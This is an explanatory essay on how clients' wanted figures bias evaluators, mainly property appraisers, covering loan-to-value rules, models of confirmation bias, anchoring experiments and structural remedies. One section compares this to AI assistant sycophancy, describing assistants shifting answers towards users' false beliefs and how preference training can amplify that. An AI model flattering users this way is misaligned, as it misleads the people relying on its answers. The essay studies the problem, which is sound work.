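# Can structural separation stop evaluators telling clients what they want? Evidence from property appraisal and AI assistants

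## How a property appraisal works, and who wants which answer

A property appraisal is a professional's written opinion of what a property would sell for on the open market on a given date. Auditors, who give opinions on company accounts, and rating agencies, which grade bonds, also sell judgements. In each case, an evaluator gives the judgement, and a client requests it and can reward or punish the evaluator for it. The client often hopes for a particular answer, called the target figure. If appraisers drift towards it, their values will differ systematically from those that an appraiser with no target figure and no stake would report, and this difference is called appraisal bias.

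Regulators have mostly tried to solve the problem through structural separation, meaning rules that separate the evaluator from the people who want a certain answer. AI assistants raise a similar problem, since their users often reveal what they hope to hear.

### Why the lender wants a second opinion on the price

A mortgage lender takes the house as collateral and can sell it to recover the debt if the borrower stops paying. The lender therefore needs to know what the house is worth apart from what one buyer has agreed to pay. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) point out in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* that the size of the loan relative to the house's value also bears on whether the borrower will default.

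Many US lenders sell the loans they make to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that turns mortgages into securities for investors, so its rules shape how lenders order appraisals. Fannie Mae's *B4-1.1-02, Lender Responsibilities* (2025) makes the lender responsible for ensuring that the property is adequate collateral. The lender must obtain a signed appraisal report for most loans, though Fannie Mae accepts some loans without one.

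The appraised value enters the lending decision through the loan-to-value ratio. For a purchase, Fannie Mae's *B2-1.2-01, Loan-to-Value (LTV) Ratios* (2022) defines it as

loan-to-value = loan ÷ the lower of (sales price, appraised value)

and rounds the result up to the next whole per cent. Take a buyer who agrees to pay $400,000 and wants to borrow $320,000. That $400,000 is the contract price, the price buyer and seller have settled on before the lender orders an appraisal. If the appraiser reports $400,000, the ratio is 80%. If the appraiser reports $430,000, the ratio is still 80%, because the formula takes the lower number. But if the appraiser reports $390,000, the ratio comes to 82.05%, which rounds up to 83%.

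The three points matter because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac won't buy a loan for more than 80% of the home's value unless the buyer takes out private mortgage insurance. To get back to 80% on a value of $390,000, the buyer must cut the loan to $312,000 and find another $8,000 in cash.

A refinancing, by contrast, has no sales price, because the owner is replacing an old mortgage with a new one. The loan-to-value ratio therefore uses the appraised value alone, and every extra dollar of appraised value lowers it.

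### From comparables to one figure

US appraisers value homes mainly by the comparable-sales method. They may also estimate what it would cost to rebuild the house or how much rent it could earn, but Fannie Mae does not accept an appraisal that relies on either estimate alone. Eriksen and colleagues break the comparable-sales method into four steps.

First, the appraiser describes the property: floor area, rooms, site, condition, quality of construction.

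Second, the appraiser chooses comparables, which are similar properties that sold recently nearby. In its policy for a new standard report, Fannie Mae (2025) asks for at least three completed sales, normally from the past twelve months. The appraiser may use older or more distant sales if they are better matches and the report explains the choice. A September 2026 revision, described in Fannie Mae's *Appraiser Update* (2026), adds that the report should identify any comparable whose most valuable lawful and feasible use differs from that of the appraised property. The new report became compulsory for most lenders on 2 November 2026, with temporary exceptions that run to May 2027, according to NAMB's guide for mortgage brokers, *The biggest appraisal change in 15+ years* (2026).

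Third, the appraiser adjusts the price of each comparable for its differences from the property. Suppose the first comparable for the $400,000 house sold for $366,000 and is 100 square feet smaller. If buyers in that area pay $100 for an extra square foot, the appraiser adds $10,000 and gets $376,000. The second sold for $400,000 but has a garage that the house lacks, so the appraiser subtracts $12,000 and gets $388,000. The third sold nine months ago for $395,000, and local prices have risen since, so the appraiser adds $11,000 and gets $406,000.

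These adjustments are supposed to come from market evidence. Fannie Mae sets no limit on their size, and its example of bad practice is an appraiser who uses a rule of thumb of $20 per square foot when market evidence supports $100. The Appraisal Foundation's *Practicing Appraisers*, in guidance from the board that writes the profession's standards, advises that an appraiser may not base an adjustment on long experience alone.

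Fourth, the appraiser combines the adjusted prices into one figure by weighting them. Equal weights on $376,000, $388,000 and $406,000 give $390,000, which is $10,000 below the contract price. But an appraiser might decide that the first comparable is a poor match and give it no weight, with one third on the second and two thirds on the third. That gives $400,000, exactly the contract price. Fannie Mae requires the appraiser to explain the weights and to stay within the range of the adjusted prices, and both figures can meet those conditions.

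No one in this example has to be dishonest. Eriksen and colleagues observe that appraisers must state a value to the exact dollar even when their own margin of error is wide. Choosing comparables, adjustments and weights takes judgement, and a competent appraiser could defend several values for the same house, so a preference for one of them can easily affect the appraisal.

### Who gains from which figure

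In a purchase, the parties care whether the appraised value reaches the contract price, because a lower value can disrupt the deal. A value above the contract price changes nothing directly.

The seller has the simplest interest, which is to avoid a low appraisal. If the appraisal is low, the seller may have to cut the price or risk losing the sale. The seller gains nothing extra from a high appraisal, because the contract already sets the price.

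The buyer has mixed interests. A low appraisal can mean a larger down payment, a higher interest rate, mortgage insurance or a refused loan, and a buyer with no spare savings may lose the house. But it also indicates that the buyer may be overpaying, and is a good argument for a lower price. Eriksen and colleagues note that buyer and seller can gain by colluding to inflate the value, which lets the buyer borrow more against the same house. Since the formula takes the lower of price and value, they must inflate both. The contract states more than the true price, the seller quietly returns the difference, and the appraisal has to support the false price.

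A real estate agent brings buyer and seller together, a mortgage broker finds the buyer a loan, and a loan officer arranges it inside the lender. Fannie Mae's *Appraiser Independence Requirements* lists real estate agents, mortgage brokers and loan originators (the people who take and arrange loan applications) among those who earn commission when a mortgage closes. A low appraisal can cost them that commission, but they lose little if the borrower defaults years after an inflated one, because someone else bears the loss.

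A lender's interest in an appraisal depends on whether it keeps the loan. A lender that keeps the loan bears the loss on bad collateral, so it has reason to want an accurate figure, while one that sells the loan may care mainly about completing the property sale. Ding and Nakamura (2015), in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct*, group lenders who do not bear the risk of their loans with buyers, sellers and agents as parties who want a figure no lower than the contract price. Interests can also conflict within a lender when its loan officers are paid by volume and its shareholders bear the losses.

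The eventual holder of the loan, whether Fannie Mae or an investor, has the clearest interest in accuracy. An inflated appraisal makes a loan look safer than it is, and if the borrower defaults, the house will sell for less than its appraised value. An appraisal that is too low does the holder little harm if the loan still goes through, because the collateral is worth more than the appraisal shows, but it hurts the holder's business if it prevents sound loans. The holder is usually not involved when the lender orders the appraisal, and the people who are involved mostly want a figure high enough for the loan to go through, whether or not it is accurate.

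The appraiser formally works for the lender. According to The Appraisal Foundation, the borrower is neither the client nor an intended user of the report in most mortgage assignments. The foundation's standards define an appraiser as someone who should be "independent, impartial, and objective".

### The contract in the appraiser's hands

US appraisers normally know the contract price before they start. Fannie Mae's *B4-1.1-05, Disclosure of Information to Appraisers* (2025) required lenders to ensure the appraiser received the complete signed sales contract and all addenda.

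The profession's own rules require appraisers to analyse the sale contract. State-licensed appraisers must follow the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP) when they appraise for federally related transactions. The current edition is from 2024, according to The Appraisal Foundation, which publishes the standards. Standards Rule 1-5(a), as quoted by Appraisal Buzz, requires an appraiser estimating market value to "analyze all agreements of sale" for the property if the information is available in the normal course of business. The 2024 edition added the words "and other transfers" to the neighbouring clause, 1-5(b), as *2024 Summary of Actions for 2024 USPAP* (2023) records. The duty to analyse the contract does not appear to be about to change. In December 2026, The Appraisal Foundation's *Discussion and Exposure Drafts* listed no draft amendment to the standards, only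 draft guidance on the use of technology.

The duty is sound for two reasons. McKissock's *Sales contract for sale of real estate property*, a piece for working appraisers, mentions concessions and items in the sale that are not real property. If the seller of the $400,000 house has promised to pay $10,000 of the buyer's costs, or is leaving the furniture, $400,000 overstates what the buyer is paying for the house itself. The price is also evidence of the house's value, because two parties with money at stake negotiated it.

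Fannie Mae forbids anyone to give an appraiser a "desired value" or a target loan amount, but each prohibition has an exception for the sales contract. The lender may therefore give the appraiser a document that states the hoped-for figure.

### The same problem in an AI assistant

Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence warrants. For example, an assistant might answer Canberra when one user asks for the capital of Australia, but answer Sydney when a second user adds that it is surely Sydney. Here the assistant is the evaluator, the user is the client, and the user's stated opinion is the target figure.

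The words "beyond what the evidence warrants" matter for assistants as they do for appraisers, because a user's remark, like a contract price, can contain real information. An assistant that ignored everything its users told it would be useless. The fault is in changing an answer more than the information justifies.

An AI assistant earns no fee and has no future business to lose. Preference training, which happens before the assistant is put to use, is the closest equivalent to a client's reward. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that score highly, often using a second model that has learned to predict the ratings. If the raters favour answers that agree with them, the training can reward agreement as well as accuracy.

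### Five ways to separate evaluator and client

A client's hopes can influence an evaluator's answer through incentives or through knowledge. Incentives influence the answer when the evaluator expects to gain by giving the one the client wants, or to suffer for withholding it. Knowledge can influence it even when the evaluator has nothing at stake, because someone who has seen a number may drift towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Incentives also depend on knowledge, since an evaluator who wants to please the client has to know what answer would do so. The five separations differ in which of these influences they block.

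A **firewall** is a rule that keeps people with a stake in the result from choosing, paying or pressuring the evaluator. One example is the Home Valuation Code of Conduct (HVCC), which took effect in the United States in May 2009. Fannie Mae's current rules bar people who earn commission on closings from ordering the appraisal, influencing the choice of appraiser or having substantive discussions about the valuation. A firewall works on the evaluator's incentives. It also stops loan officers from dropping hints, but this withholds little from an appraiser who has the sale contract, which states the agreed price.

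An intermediary can pass the client's request to an evaluator. In US appraisal, an appraisal management company (AMC) receives the lender's order and assigns an appraiser. This also changes the appraiser's incentives, because the appraiser no longer depends on one loan officer's goodwill. But the appraiser depends on the AMC, which depends on the lender, so the lender may still be able to apply pressure through the AMC. An intermediary could also remove the target figure from the request, but an AMC that forwards the sales contract still gives the appraiser that figure.

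Rotation limits how long one evaluator may serve the same client or value the same asset. An evaluator whose term is about to end has less future business to protect. A successor hasn't spent years learning what the client likes and has no earlier figure of their own to defend. However, the successor will still see this year's target figure if the client supplies it.

A regulator or a common fund, rather than the party that wants the favourable answer, might choose and pay the evaluator. This acts on incentives alone, and it goes further than a firewall. A firewall changes only which of the lender's staff choose the appraiser, and the lender still pays.

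Blinding withholds the target figure or the client's identity from the evaluator. An appraiser who doesn't see the figure but knows that low values are unwelcome still has an incentive to raise the valuation, though they don't know how far is enough. Hiding the client's identity also reduces the incentive, because an evaluator cannot seek favour with a client they cannot identify. In property appraisal, withholding the contract to hide the price also hides the concessions in it, unless someone passes those on separately with the price removed.

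Training shapes whatever incentive an AI assistant has, and the assistant learns the user's opinion later, when it reads the question. Changing whose ratings count in preference training is thus the closest counterpart to changing who pays the appraiser. Deleting the user's opinion from the question before the assistant reads it is a form of blinding.

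## Models of why an evaluator reports the wanted figure

An appraiser whose own estimate falls below the contract price can report that estimate or a higher figure. *Information Losses in Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura, 2015) models this choice as a trade-off. Reporting the lower estimate may cause the deal to fall through, but reporting a higher figure hides the appraiser's estimate from the lender, who may then lend too much against the house.

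### Losing the deal or losing information

Call the appraiser's own estimate *m*, the contract price *p* and the reported value *v*. The estimate *m* already takes honest account of the price, along with the comparables. If *m* is at or above *p*, the appraiser reports *m*, since a higher figure gains nothing. If *m* is below *p*, the appraiser picks the *v* between them that minimises

cost = b(p − v) + d(v − m)²

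The first term is the expected cost of losing the deal. It grows in proportion to the shortfall, because a lower value reduces the loan and makes the buyer less likely to find the difference. The second term is the added credit loss from an overstated value. Calem and colleagues square it because an inflated value raises both the chance of default and the loss if the borrower defaults.

Raising the report by a dollar saves the appraiser *b* and costs 2d(v − m). That cost starts at zero and grows, so the appraiser always gains by inflating a low estimate a little. The appraiser keeps raising the report until it is b/2d above *m* or reaches *p*, whichever comes first. The appraiser therefore reports the contract price for any estimate less than b/2d below it, and overstates any lower estimate by b/2d.

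Calem and colleagues compared this model with about 800,000 US appraisals from 2007 to early 2012. It fitted well when b/2d was about 8% of the price, or $24,000 on a $300,000 house. With that value, the model predicted that 39% of appraisals would exactly equal the contract price. In the records, 34% did, and there was a surplus of similar size just above that price. The good fit supports the model only modestly, because they chose the 8% to match the records.

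In the model, the appraiser minimises the lender's costs and is neither corrupt nor in conflict with the lender. The problem comes from the rule that loan-to-value uses the lower of price and appraisal. Even if both numbers are unbiased, the lower one is too low on average by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the gap between them, or nearly 3% when that standard deviation is 7%. The rule can also force a lender to change the terms of a loan when the extra risk is too small to justify disturbing the sale. Calem and colleagues therefore suggest using the contract price as the property's value and reporting the appraisal alongside it.

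### A simplified version with a threshold

A simplified version of the model makes it easier to see what each remedy does. Suppose that any report below *p* costs the appraiser the same amount, *L*, however small the shortfall, and that distortion costs *k* times the squared gap between report and estimate. A report somewhere between *m* and *p* would incur both costs, so the appraiser considers only *m*, which costs *L*, and *p*, which costs k(p − m)². The appraiser confirms the contract price when

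k(p − m)² < L, which is the same as p − m < √(L/k)

The square root is the appraiser's tolerance, the largest gap between estimate and contract price at which they will still report the contract price. Suppose the contract price is $300,000, the estimate is $292,000 and the tolerance is $12,000. The gap is $8,000, so the appraiser reports $300,000. Because the tolerance varies with the square root of *L*, halving *L* cuts it only to about $8,485, and the appraiser still reports $300,000. *L* would have to fall by more than 55% for the appraiser to report $292,000.

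In the original model, the tolerance is b/2d, so halving the cost of a lost deal halves the tolerance. The table starts both versions at $12,000 and then halves that cost.

| Appraiser's own estimate | Simplified version | Simplified, L halved | Original model | Original, b halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $298,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $292,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $298,000 |
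| $286,000 | $286,000 | $286,000 | $298,000 | $292,000 |
| $280,000 | $280,000 | $280,000 | $292,000 | $286,000 |

A fixed cost fits a contract that lets the buyer withdraw after any shortfall, and a cost that rises with the shortfall fits a buyer with some spare cash. The simplified model puts no appraisals just below the contract price, while the original puts 1.4% within about 1% below it. The share in the records is 0.4%, so the truth probably lies between the two models.

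Both versions predict that reports will cluster exactly at *p*, because everyone whose estimate is within the tolerance of *p* reports *p*. Suppose ten appraisers each value a different house with a contract price of $300,000, and their own estimates are $280,000, $286,000, $290,000, $294,000, $298,000, $302,000, $306,000, $310,000, $314,000 and $320,000. If they all reported honestly, the confirmation rate (the share of appraisals at or above the contract price) would be 50%. With a tolerance of $12,000 in the simplified version, three of the low estimates become $300,000 and the rate rises to 80%. Halving *L* lowers the rate to 70%.

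A firewall works by lowering *L*, since a loan officer who cannot choose the appraiser cannot withhold the next order. Calem and colleagues found less confirmation after the HVCC, relative to loans the code did not cover. But *L* stays above zero as long as the lender wants the sale to go through.

Checks raise *k*. For example, a reviewer might compare the appraisal with a statistical estimate of the house's value and penalise an appraiser who strays too far from it. Doubling *k* has the same effect on the tolerance as halving *L*. *k* also changes with the market, because an inflated value does less harm when defaults are rare. Calem and colleagues found more confirmation where house prices had been rising and less where foreclosures were common. Appraisals are thus least informative in a boom, when lenders are most likely to lend against inflated prices.

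Blinding hides *p* from the appraiser. Palim and Rosenblatt, two Fannie Mae economists, suggested considering blinding in their 2016 commentary *Opportunities to Improve the Value of Appraisals*. An appraiser who does not know the price can match it only by luck, so the pile-up should disappear. But *L* remains, so the appraiser might still add a few per cent to every estimate.

### A threat that nobody makes

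Lost sales alone may not explain a tolerance as wide as 8%. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues, 2018), which presents a later version of the model, cites a study by Hamilton Fout and Vincent Yao in which 32% of sales with a below-price appraisal fell through, against 25% of all sales. More often, buyers and sellers renegotiated a lower price, which happened in 51% of cases after a low appraisal and 8% otherwise. The later paper therefore allows the cost of a low report to include losses to real estate agents, and the cost of distortion to include damage to the appraiser's professional reputation.

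The appraiser's own interest is mostly in future orders. *Relational Contracts, Reputational Concerns, and Appraiser Behavior* (Agarwal, Song and Yao, 2017) reports that the fee was about $450 in 2017 whatever the value, and the appraiser collects it even if the sale collapses. A low report would therefore cost the appraiser almost nothing in a single job for a stranger.

An appraiser who expects repeat business has more to lose from a low appraisal. Suppose a lender pays an appraiser $9,000 a year for 20 appraisals and is expected to continue for five years. If one low appraisal creates a 10% chance that the lender goes elsewhere, it costs the appraiser $4,500 in expected fees, ten times the fee for that appraisal.

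A loan officer can press an appraiser for the wanted figure without making a threat. After a low appraisal, the officer places the next order with someone else and gives no reason, and the appraiser can guess why. Economists call this a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they want the relationship to continue. It works only if both can tell a welcome result from an unwelcome one, which is easy here because they can compare the appraisal with the contract price. Taking the choice of appraiser away from the loan officer would weaken the arrangement, but banning threats would not, because it doesn't depend on them. The punishment appears to be real but mild. In the records Agarwal and colleagues studied, one extra below-price appraisal cut an appraiser's later business from that lender by 3.7%.

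Wanting future business can also keep an evaluator honest, if other clients value a reputation for accuracy. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that among potentially distressed companies, auditors were more likely to give the larger ones a going-concern report, which warns that the company may not survive. An auditor has more fees to lose by offending a large client, but apparently also more reputation to lose if that client fails after a clean report. In the simplified model, a large client can raise both *L* and *k*, and theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

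### Anchoring as the rival explanation

Anchoring could produce the same result without any incentive, if an appraiser reads $300,000 in the contract and unknowingly favours comparables that support it. Eriksen and colleagues raised this possibility about the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, which reduced appraisers' financial incentives but still let them see the contract price. A simple model of anchoring is v = m + w(p − m), where *w* is the strength of the anchoring. If *w* is one half and the contract price *p* is $300,000, an initial estimate *m* of $292,000 becomes a reported value *v* of $296,000.

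Anchoring would also lower an estimate of $308,000 to $304,000, though an appraiser who wants to please the lender has no reason to lower it. Anchoring should therefore produce clusters of appraisals both just above and just below the contract price. In 1.3 million mortgage applications from 2013 to 2015, Calem and colleagues found that 25.6% of appraisals were above the price by no more than 1%, while only 0.7% were below it by no more than 1%. This asymmetry favours incentives over anchoring as the explanation. It also counts against the innocent explanation that appraisers defer to the price because it is good evidence, since they should then lower high estimates too.

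Another test is to compare appraisals where the appraiser knows the price but the stakes differ. Mortgage insurance becomes more expensive in steps, at loan-to-value ratios such as 80%, 90% and 95%. If the appraisal comes in even slightly below the price, a buyer borrowing exactly 80% of the price crosses a step, whereas a buyer borrowing 78% may not. Lenders routinely tell appraisers both the price and the loan amount, so appraisers can work out how close a buyer is to a step. Calem and colleagues found that appraisals that did not exceed the price matched it exactly about 9 percentage points more often at these steps than away from them. Automated valuations, which a computer makes from sales data, showed no such pattern.

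Buyers at the steps might have less money and bid less, which would make low appraisals rarer without any bias. Calem and colleagues found that this explains only part of the difference. Above 80%, below-price appraisals were 4.3 points rarer at the steps, but contract prices that exceeded a statistical estimate were only 2.7 points rarer. Anchoring does not obviously explain the rest, because the contract price is equally visible at 78% and at 80%.

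Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias*, found more bias when appraisers dealt with loan officers and brokers they worked with often. Anchoring alone should not produce this difference, because it should not depend on who sends the contract.

None of this rules out anchoring. The clearest evidence for it would be an experiment in which people with nothing to gain still move towards a number they have seen. Hiding the price does not separate the explanations, since both predict that the pile-up will disappear. Agarwal and colleagues found no pile-up when banks ordered appraisals of repossessed homes before putting them up for sale, when there was no contract price yet, but both explanations predict that result.

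Incentives can also change how an evaluator reads the evidence. *Contingent economic rents*, an experiment with 73 audit partners, varied whether the audit firm had underbid to win the client and whether the client also bought other services. The prospect of future income made partners keener to keep the client, and they began to read the evidence in the client's favour before they had reached a decision. An appraiser influenced in this way would sincerely believe that the house was worth $300,000, so a penalty for knowingly false reports would do little. Removing the incentive or the wanted figure could still help.

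### From yes-men to preference training

An evaluator can have reason to conform even without future orders, if the person judging the work can check it only against their own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this happens inside a firm. In the model, as explained in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants an employee to work at estimating some quantity and has only a rougher estimate to compare the answer with. If nobody will ever learn the truth, the boss has to reward closeness to that rougher estimate, so the employee gains by shading the report towards what the boss probably thinks. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep reports honest.

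People who rate an AI assistant's answers are often in the boss's position. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when their ratings will make an assistant more agreeable. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.) They consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief. Let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let *r* be the learned reward, the score from a model that predicts raters' preferences. Idealised training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. The number *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. It follows that

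change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) ÷ Z

where *Z* is the average of e^(βr), and both the average and the covariance are over the answers the model gave before this training. Agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers tend to carry the larger weights. If the training pushes only gently, this comes down to whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

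Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, agreeing answers score 1, correcting answers score 0, and *β* is 1. Agreement gets a weight of 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087 and correction keeps a weight of 0.6, so the trained model agrees 64% of the time. If the scores were reversed, it would agree 20% of the time. Under the original scores, a model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 2.7%, so training adds little agreement when the model already rarely agrees with the false belief.

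The scores come from raters who compare pairs of answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward if and only if the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive. Raters favouring agreement in most pairs is not enough. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction. When the reward model fits the preferences imperfectly, the raters' bias must exceed a margin that depends on the misfit.

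Shapira and colleagues also looked for the reward gap in practice. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. With more answers per question, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. Preference training need not make an assistant more sycophantic on every question, since corrections scored higher on most of these.

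The proofs assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can fit any function, and training that reaches its exact optimum, none of which real training has. Comparing average rewards can also fail when training optimizes strongly for reward, because a few answers that agree with the user and score extremely high can outweigh a lower average.

Like *L*, the reward gap creates an incentive to agree. But this incentive comes from raters during training, not from the user, so a firewall around a finished assistant would have no incentive left to block. To reduce the gap, a developer has to change the ratings or the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such change, a penalty on agreement with false beliefs. In the example above, the penalty is 1, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 40%. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect during training whether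 a response agrees with the user's belief and whether that belief is false.

The parallel would be closer if the person who asked the question also rated the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophancy, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They did not test this.

*k* has no good counterpart either. Training does penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, but that behaviour may itself be wrong, so the penalty can preserve errors as well as correct answers. The theorem also takes the initial 40% as given, so it explains how training can amplify agreement but not why a model would agree with a false belief before being rewarded for doing so.

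## Laboratory experiments on appraisers and other hired experts

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested anchoring by taking real estate agents and students through a house for sale and asking them what it was worth. Everyone received the same information except for the listing price, and no one gained anything by agreeing with it.

In one version, 47 agents saw one of four listing prices for a house with an independent appraisal of $135,000. Agents who saw $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, while those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. In the anchoring model v = m + w(p − m), two groups with the same initial estimate should differ by *w* times the gap between the prices they saw. Here the valuations differed by $14,550 and the prices by $30,000, so *w* is about 0.49. Most of the difference arose between the listing prices of $119,900 and $129,900, where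 the average valuation rose to $126,772. But only about a dozen agents saw each price, which is too few to be sure of the pattern.

The students' estimates also moved. *Market Feedback and Valuation Judgment* (Freybote, 2012) reviews this research and notes that implausible listing prices had as strong an effect as plausible ones. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a later experiment with agents and students, in which the effect on agents was 67% of the gap between the high and low listing prices.

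Some of this movement may be reasonable, because a seller's asking price gives some information about the house. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) used a number that gave no information about the answer. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

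 They knew that the number was random and it still affected them.

### Which numbers move appraisers

Unlike real estate agents, appraisers train to value houses. In experiments on appraisers, researchers usually give participants a file on a property and its comparables, adding a number for some but not for a control group.

The results depend on how well the appraisers know the area. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, showed appraisers an anonymous expert's value for a property in an area they knew, and found no statistically significant effect. Diaz and Hansz (1997), in *How valuers use the value opinions of others*, repeated the test with appraisers who did not know the area, and their values moved towards the expert's. Many later experiments also use unfamiliar areas, so they probably overstate how much seeing a number influences appraisers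 who work locally.

Some kinds of numbers also influence appraisers more than others. In *The use of reference points in valuation judgment* (2001), Diaz and Hansz found that the contract price of a comparable whose sale had not yet closed moved appraisers most, followed by the contract price of the property itself and then other experts' opinions. No client wanted the appraiser to match the comparable's price, so incentives do not easily explain that result. But appraisers should give a comparable's price some weight, because it is legitimate evidence.

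Knowing the agreed price can affect an appraisal before the appraiser calculates anything. Gallimore and Wolverton (1997) found that appraisers in the United States and Britain who knew the pending sale price chose worse comparables and reached biased final values. An earlier experiment by Wolverton, which Freybote describes, found that the sale price affected the choice of comparables but the listing price did not. Cypher and Hansz (2003) found no sign that commercial appraisers anchored on a property's value for tax purposes. Appraisers may therefore respond mainly to numbers that matter in their work, although a null result from a small experiment is weak evidence that a number has no effect.

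The most recent test used students sitting their final exams in property valuation at two Swedish universities. Palm and Bengtsson (2026), in *Anchor effects in appraisals*, randomly gave each student a high or low number and asked them to value a property from comparables. The number significantly affected the valuations of students with a social science background, but not those of engineering students. The students had a reason to be accurate and no client to please, so the effect looks like anchoring. Palm and Bengtsson attribute the difference to the engineering students' training in working with models, but the students chose their own courses, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

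### Warnings and better data

The easiest remedy would be to warn appraisers about the number, much as a developer might instruct an AI assistant to ignore the user's view, but the evidence that warnings work is poor. *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems* (Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How, 2019) describes an experiment by George and colleagues (2000) in which valuation software warned users about anchoring on a listing price. The warning did not eliminate the effect.

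Evans and colleagues ran their own test with 42 South African valuers and 46 students. All of them valued an office building after reading that the owner had a pending sale at R11 million, a deliberately low price. About half used software that explained anchoring at the end and let them revise their estimate with a slider. Only 3 of the 21 valuers who used it revised their estimates, compared with 13 of 20 students. Nine of these 16 people moved *towards* the R11 million, possibly because they misunderstood the explanation. Since everyone saw the same price, the experiment could not measure how far that price had moved their initial estimates.

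Software that changes how people work may be more effective than a warning. Lausberg and Dust (2017) compared three versions of a valuation program: a basic one, one with a warning, and one that also guided users through each step and made them compare sources of market data. The guided version reduced anchoring and the spread of values, while the results for the warning alone were less convincing. In the South African test, however, the guided version did not significantly reduce the spread.

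Tidwell and Gallimore (2014) gave some appraisers access to CoStar, a large database of commercial property sales. Only the appraisers without it showed signs of anchoring on an earlier expert's opinion. But Freybote points out that in Tidwell's earlier report of this work, the two groups' average values did not differ significantly. Better data may weaken anchoring, but this experiment does not establish it.

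### Feedback and pressure from clients

Experiments on feedback more closely resemble an appraiser's usual work, in which clients react to one appraisal before ordering the next. Hansz and Diaz (2001), in *Valuation Bias in Commercial Appraisal*, asked commercial appraisers to value a property, then told some of them that it had sold for more or less than their estimate. All the appraisers then valued an unrelated property. Those who had been told of a higher sale price gave significantly higher values than a control group. Those who had been told of a lower price gave lower values, but the difference was not significant.

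Freybote reports the first effect as 0.92 standard deviations and the second as 0.35. Simple anchoring does not explain the first effect well, because the sale price belonged to a different property. Hansz and Diaz suggested that appraisers had learned from their clients to correct low values but not high ones. They also considered optimism about a rising market, and the possibility that feedback made cautious appraisers more confident. The asymmetry is uncertain, because the difference between a significant effect and an insignificant one may not itself be significant.

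Freybote repeated the experiment in late 2011, when the housing market was depressed. She recruited 40 residential appraisers in Portland, Oregon, and divided them into four groups of ten. They valued vacant land in Georgia, and two of the groups then received a note from the seller's broker with a sale price 15% above or below their estimate. Neither group's valuation of a second plot differed significantly from the control group's.

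By then, the participants received 62% of their work through AMCs, and Freybote suggested that they might have stopped reacting to feedback because lenders no longer gave it to them directly. The experiment is too small to support that explanation, which would be encouraging for firewalls. With groups of ten, it had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the original effect of 0.92 standard deviations if that effect was still present. The market and the type of appraiser had also changed since the original experiment.

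Appraisers can also infer what a client needs from a number, such as the amount of a pending mortgage. In *The use of a pending mortgage reference point in valuation judgment* (2004), Hansz gave appraisers identical valuation problems but told only some of them the mortgage amount. Those appraisers gave significantly higher values. The experiment shows that knowing the amount raised their valuations, but not why, because the amount is both a possible anchor and a sign of what the client needs.

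Diaz and Hansz (2010), in *A taxonomic field investigation in to induced bias*, studied real appraisals of homes. They worked out what an unbiased set of values should look like, then compared it with values from appraisers who had faced pressure to overvalue and from appraisers who had not. Only the values given under pressure were inconsistent with the unbiased set. The appraisals had real consequences, but the pressure was not randomly assigned, and clients may push hardest when the price is already doubtful.

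In a 1999 survey by Wolverton and Gallimore, summarised by Diaz and Hansz, appraisers said their job was to estimate market value but believed that lenders expected them to validate the pending sale price. Kinnard, Lenk and Worzala (1997) found that whether commercial appraisers revised a value at a client's request depended on the client's size, but not on the size of the change requested. Because appraisers could lose more business by displeasing a larger client, this is some of the most direct experimental evidence that incentives influence them.

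### The same files for the prosecution and the defence

An experiment that isolates the effect of working for one side has to change only the client, without supplying a target figure. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files, but led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

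The experts used two standard tools to score the offenders in four files from real past cases. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. The experts knew which direction would help their side, but no one had given them a score to aim for, so anchoring cannot explain the result.

RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) reports that the bias was stronger on the Psychopathy Checklist than on the Static-99R, where the difference was significant for only one of the four offenders. The checklist requires judgements such as whether an offender is "glib", while the Static-99R, which predicts sexual reoffending, leaves less to judgement. Appraisers must choose and weight comparables, so their work probably resembles the checklist more closely.

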